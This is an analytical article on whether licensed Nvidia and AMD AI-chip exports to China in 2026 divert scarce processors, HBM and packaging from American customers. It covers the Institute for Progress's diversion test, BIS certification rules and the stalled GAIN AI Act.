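Processors, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging were all in short supply in 2026, and the scarcest of the three limits how many chips Nvidia can finish. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand for its 3 nm process was three times what it could supply. IFP reports that some customers offered twice the normal price. The three main memory makers had sold all their HBM for 2026, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory. Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's expected packaging output for the year.

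Nvidia's order figures show the same shortage. In October 2025 the company expected $500 billion in orders for its Blackwell and Rubin chips for 2025 and 2026. By March 2026 Huang expected to sell at least $1 trillion worth through 2027 and said supply would still fall short.

Nvidia reportedly had unfilled orders for 3.6 million Blackwell chips in late 2025, which would take about seven months to fill at its estimated 2026 output of 5.9 million AI chips. A customer could wait much longer or shorter than that, depending on its contract. ABC News reported on 3 December 2026, citing S&P Global Market Intelligence, that manufacturing, packaging and memory suppliers were still struggling to keep up with demand.

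### How the Institute for Progress tests for diversion

The Institute for Progress (IFP), which opposes large H200 sales, published a method in March 2026 for deciding whether a Chinese order takes supply from American customers. Here "diversion" means this loss of supply, not smuggling. The method treats chips in stock separately from chips Nvidia still has to make.

Selling chips already in stock to China leaves American customers without them only if at least one of those customers would buy them at the same price. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Its worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025, which suggests that few customers wanted more. But the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. At $4.00 an hour, renting out a chip bought for $27,000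 would recover its purchase price in about nine months of continuous use, before electricity and other costs.

An American cloud company with spare power would therefore have had a good reason to buy H200s at the Chinese price. Few did, perhaps because they had little spare power or preferred to save it for Blackwells. Some large American customers could also reportedly get H200s for $17,000 to $19,000, so $27,000 may not have been a bargain for them. IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting existing stock would divert supply.

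For new production, the test has three conditions:

1. The Chinese and American orders use at least one of the same inputs.
2. That input is in short supply.
3. The inputs would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

IFP judged all three very likely to hold in 2026. It also cited reports that in early March, while waiting for Chinese import approvals, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity from H200s to its new Vera Rubin chips. The parts it didn't use for China therefore went into newer chips.

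### The test applied to 100,000 H200s

An order for 100,000 H200s is close to what Nvidia sold under license in a quarter. Reuters reported $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales, which would be about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each.

If the chips come from stock, the loss depends on how many Americans wanted to buy. Under IFP's very strict test, the whole Chinese order would count as a diversion even if only one American university would pay $27,000 each for 100 H200s and couldn't get them at that price. Counting the affected chips would be more useful. The university might also still get its 100 H200s from Nvidia's remaining stock by paying $30,000 each.

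If Nvidia makes the chips, they need 600,000 memory stacks, which is enough for 75,000 B200s at eight stacks each. The table compares this case with others. Its row on processor production assumes that an H200 uses about half as much silicon as a B200, because a B200 has two dies, each similar in size to the H200's single die.

| Source of the 100,000 H200s | What American buyers lose | Loss in H100-equivalents |
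|---|---|---|
| Stock that no American wants | Nothing | 0 |
| Stock, with American buyers for 20,000 | 20,000 H200s | 20,000 |
| New production, processors scarce | 50,000 B200s | 114,000 |
| New production, HBM stacks scarce | 75,000 B200s | 171,000 |

The last two rows are upper limits, calculated as if suppliers can't make any more of the scarce part and every displaced chip would have gone to an American buyer. IFP puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent. If the same share of the displaced B200s would have gone to Americans, they would lose about 128,000 H100-equivalents when memory is scarce, which is still more than the 100,000 that China gains. The American loss would be smaller than China's gain only if Americans would have bought less than about 59 percent of the displaced chips.

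The H200 and B200 use the same type of memory stack, so Nvidia can move stacks from one to the other without its suppliers changing anything. Rubin chips use a newer type, HBM4, so making more H200s would reduce the supply of Rubins only if memory makers or TSMC changed what they produced, which takes longer. A short run of H200s would therefore mainly reduce the supply of B200s, while years of sales to China could also delay newer generations.

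IFP estimates that each H200 sold to China could deprive American buyers of nearly twice its computing power if it displaces AMD's MI355X. That estimate is based on the number of memory stacks each chip uses, but the MI355X's stacks have twelve layers of memory while the H200's have eight. If the layers are the scarce part, the memory in 100,000 H200s would supply only 50,000 MI355Xs, and American buyers would lose about 1.3 times as much computing power as China gained.

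Nvidia could also buy extra manufacturing capacity instead of using what it has already booked. If Google lost that capacity, companies that rent Google's TPUs would wait longer. If Apple lost it, the shortage would affect iPhones and Macs rather than American AI developers.

The delay from one order would be short. Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips a year, or 75,000 in under five days, so an order for 100,000 H200s would delay its other orders by about that long. An order for 1 million would delay them by more than six weeks. These delays matter to a developer racing its rivals, but they are a weaker reason to refuse a small order than China's gain, which lasts as long as the chips keep working.

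### What exporters must certify

BIS's rule is stricter than IFP's test in some respects and looser in others. According to the Federal Register, the exporter must show that its sales to China won't make any American customer wait longer for chips to be used in the United States. This covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so it protects Americans waiting for gaming graphics cards as well as those waiting for B200s. IFP reports that Nvidia was expected to cut production of some gaming cards by 30 to 40 percent to free memory for AI chips. Read literally, the condition would rule out nearly any sale that required new production.

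The rule also tells exporters to consider "normal lead times" but doesn't define the term. If an American customer normally waits seven months, an exporter could argue that a seven-month wait is not a delay. IFP suggests comparing current delivery times with those of the past 24 months, which would weaken that argument.

The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not divert "global foundry capacity" from American users. TSMC is a foundry, but the companies that make HBM are usually called memory makers, so an exporter could claim that this part of the condition doesn't cover HBM, the scarcest input. And the exporter can't know what TSMC would do with the capacity if the Chinese order disappeared. IFP recommends that BIS ask TSMC and the memory makers directly, and count missing information against the application.

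The condition doesn't cover price. If Nvidia offered China a lower price than it offered American customers, it could still certify that nobody's order was late. IFP wants BIS to ask for both prices.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers. This is plausible for chips already in stock. BIS had approved at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips by May 2026, and Nvidia had reportedly started the year with 700,000 H200s. But it made about 250,000 more by early March and then restarted production. The claim is less plausible for those chips, because Nvidia was telling investors that supply was short. Industry sources told IFP that the packaging company Amkor was handling most of the H200s for China, which would ease the shortage at TSMC but not the memory shortage.

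AMD's licences raise more doubt. IFP estimated that AMD had sold only about 79,200 MI325Xs worldwide by late 2025 and could export about 29,600 under the 50 percent cap, but BIS approved at least 300,000 AMD chips. If these were MI325Xs, AMD would have had to make most of them with scarce parts. BIS has not published the evidence behind its approvals. The Information reported that staff were under pressure to work faster, which gives some reason to doubt that they checked every certification closely.

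### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have put a stronger version of this principle into law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, led the proposal, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. A company would have had to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China or another country of concern. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not offering the foreign buyer better terms.

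First refusal would remove much of the guesswork about chips in stock. If Nvidia offered Americans 100,000 H200s at $27,000 each and they bought 20,000, officials would know that the other 80,000 could go abroad without leaving an American buyer short of H200s. It would be less help to a customer who wanted B200s, which use the same memory, because that customer would decline the H200s and still have to wait. The backlog condition would protect that customer, but Nvidia's newest chips are all in short supply, so applying the condition to the whole product range could amount to an export ban.

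Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve others, so the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist. Huang said in December 2025 that the bill would harm the United States more than the AI Diffusion Rule. His objection was stronger for unsold H200s than for new production. The White House also opposed the bill.

Another objection is that large American companies could use first refusal to hold back competitors. Microsoft and Amazon, which reportedly supported the bill, would have been among the buyers best placed to use it. A time limit on each offer and a requirement to pay promptly would reduce the risk, though a rich company could still buy chips it didn't need. Huang accepts some priority for Americans in principle, but even if Nvidia offered them its most advanced chips first, it could still delay some of their orders to make older chips for China.

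Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025, and it has not become law. Interest in export legislation grew again after the Megaspeed scandal, and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes many Republicans as open to tighter rules. On 8 December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, listed three export control bills in the House's new defence bill, but the GAIN AI Act was not one of them. IFP describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as part of the same effort to put American buyers first, so some of the GAIN AI Act's approach could still pass through that bill.

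### If supply catches up

A shortage this severe will probably last into 2027. IFP cites a forecast that AI chips will take 86 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output that year, up from about 60 percent in 2026. SK Hynix and Micron are building new memory plants, but neither expected mass production from them before 2027. A fall in demand for AI could end the shortage sooner.

Once factories could fill every order, exports would no longer take chips from American buyers, which would strengthen the case for selling to allies. Nvidia would also gain more from each sale to China, because the parts would no longer be needed for another customer's order.

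The security case for limits would change much less. On the earlier estimates for 2026, exporting 1 million H200s would roughly halve the American advantage in new computing power whether or not suppliers could make extra chips, because nearly all of the drop would come from China's gains.

At that point, the BIS supply condition would be easy to satisfy, and American customers would turn down most offers under a first-refusal rule. Neither measure would then do much to restrain sales to China. Officials who had relied on them to keep those sales low would need a separate limit on the computing power China receives.
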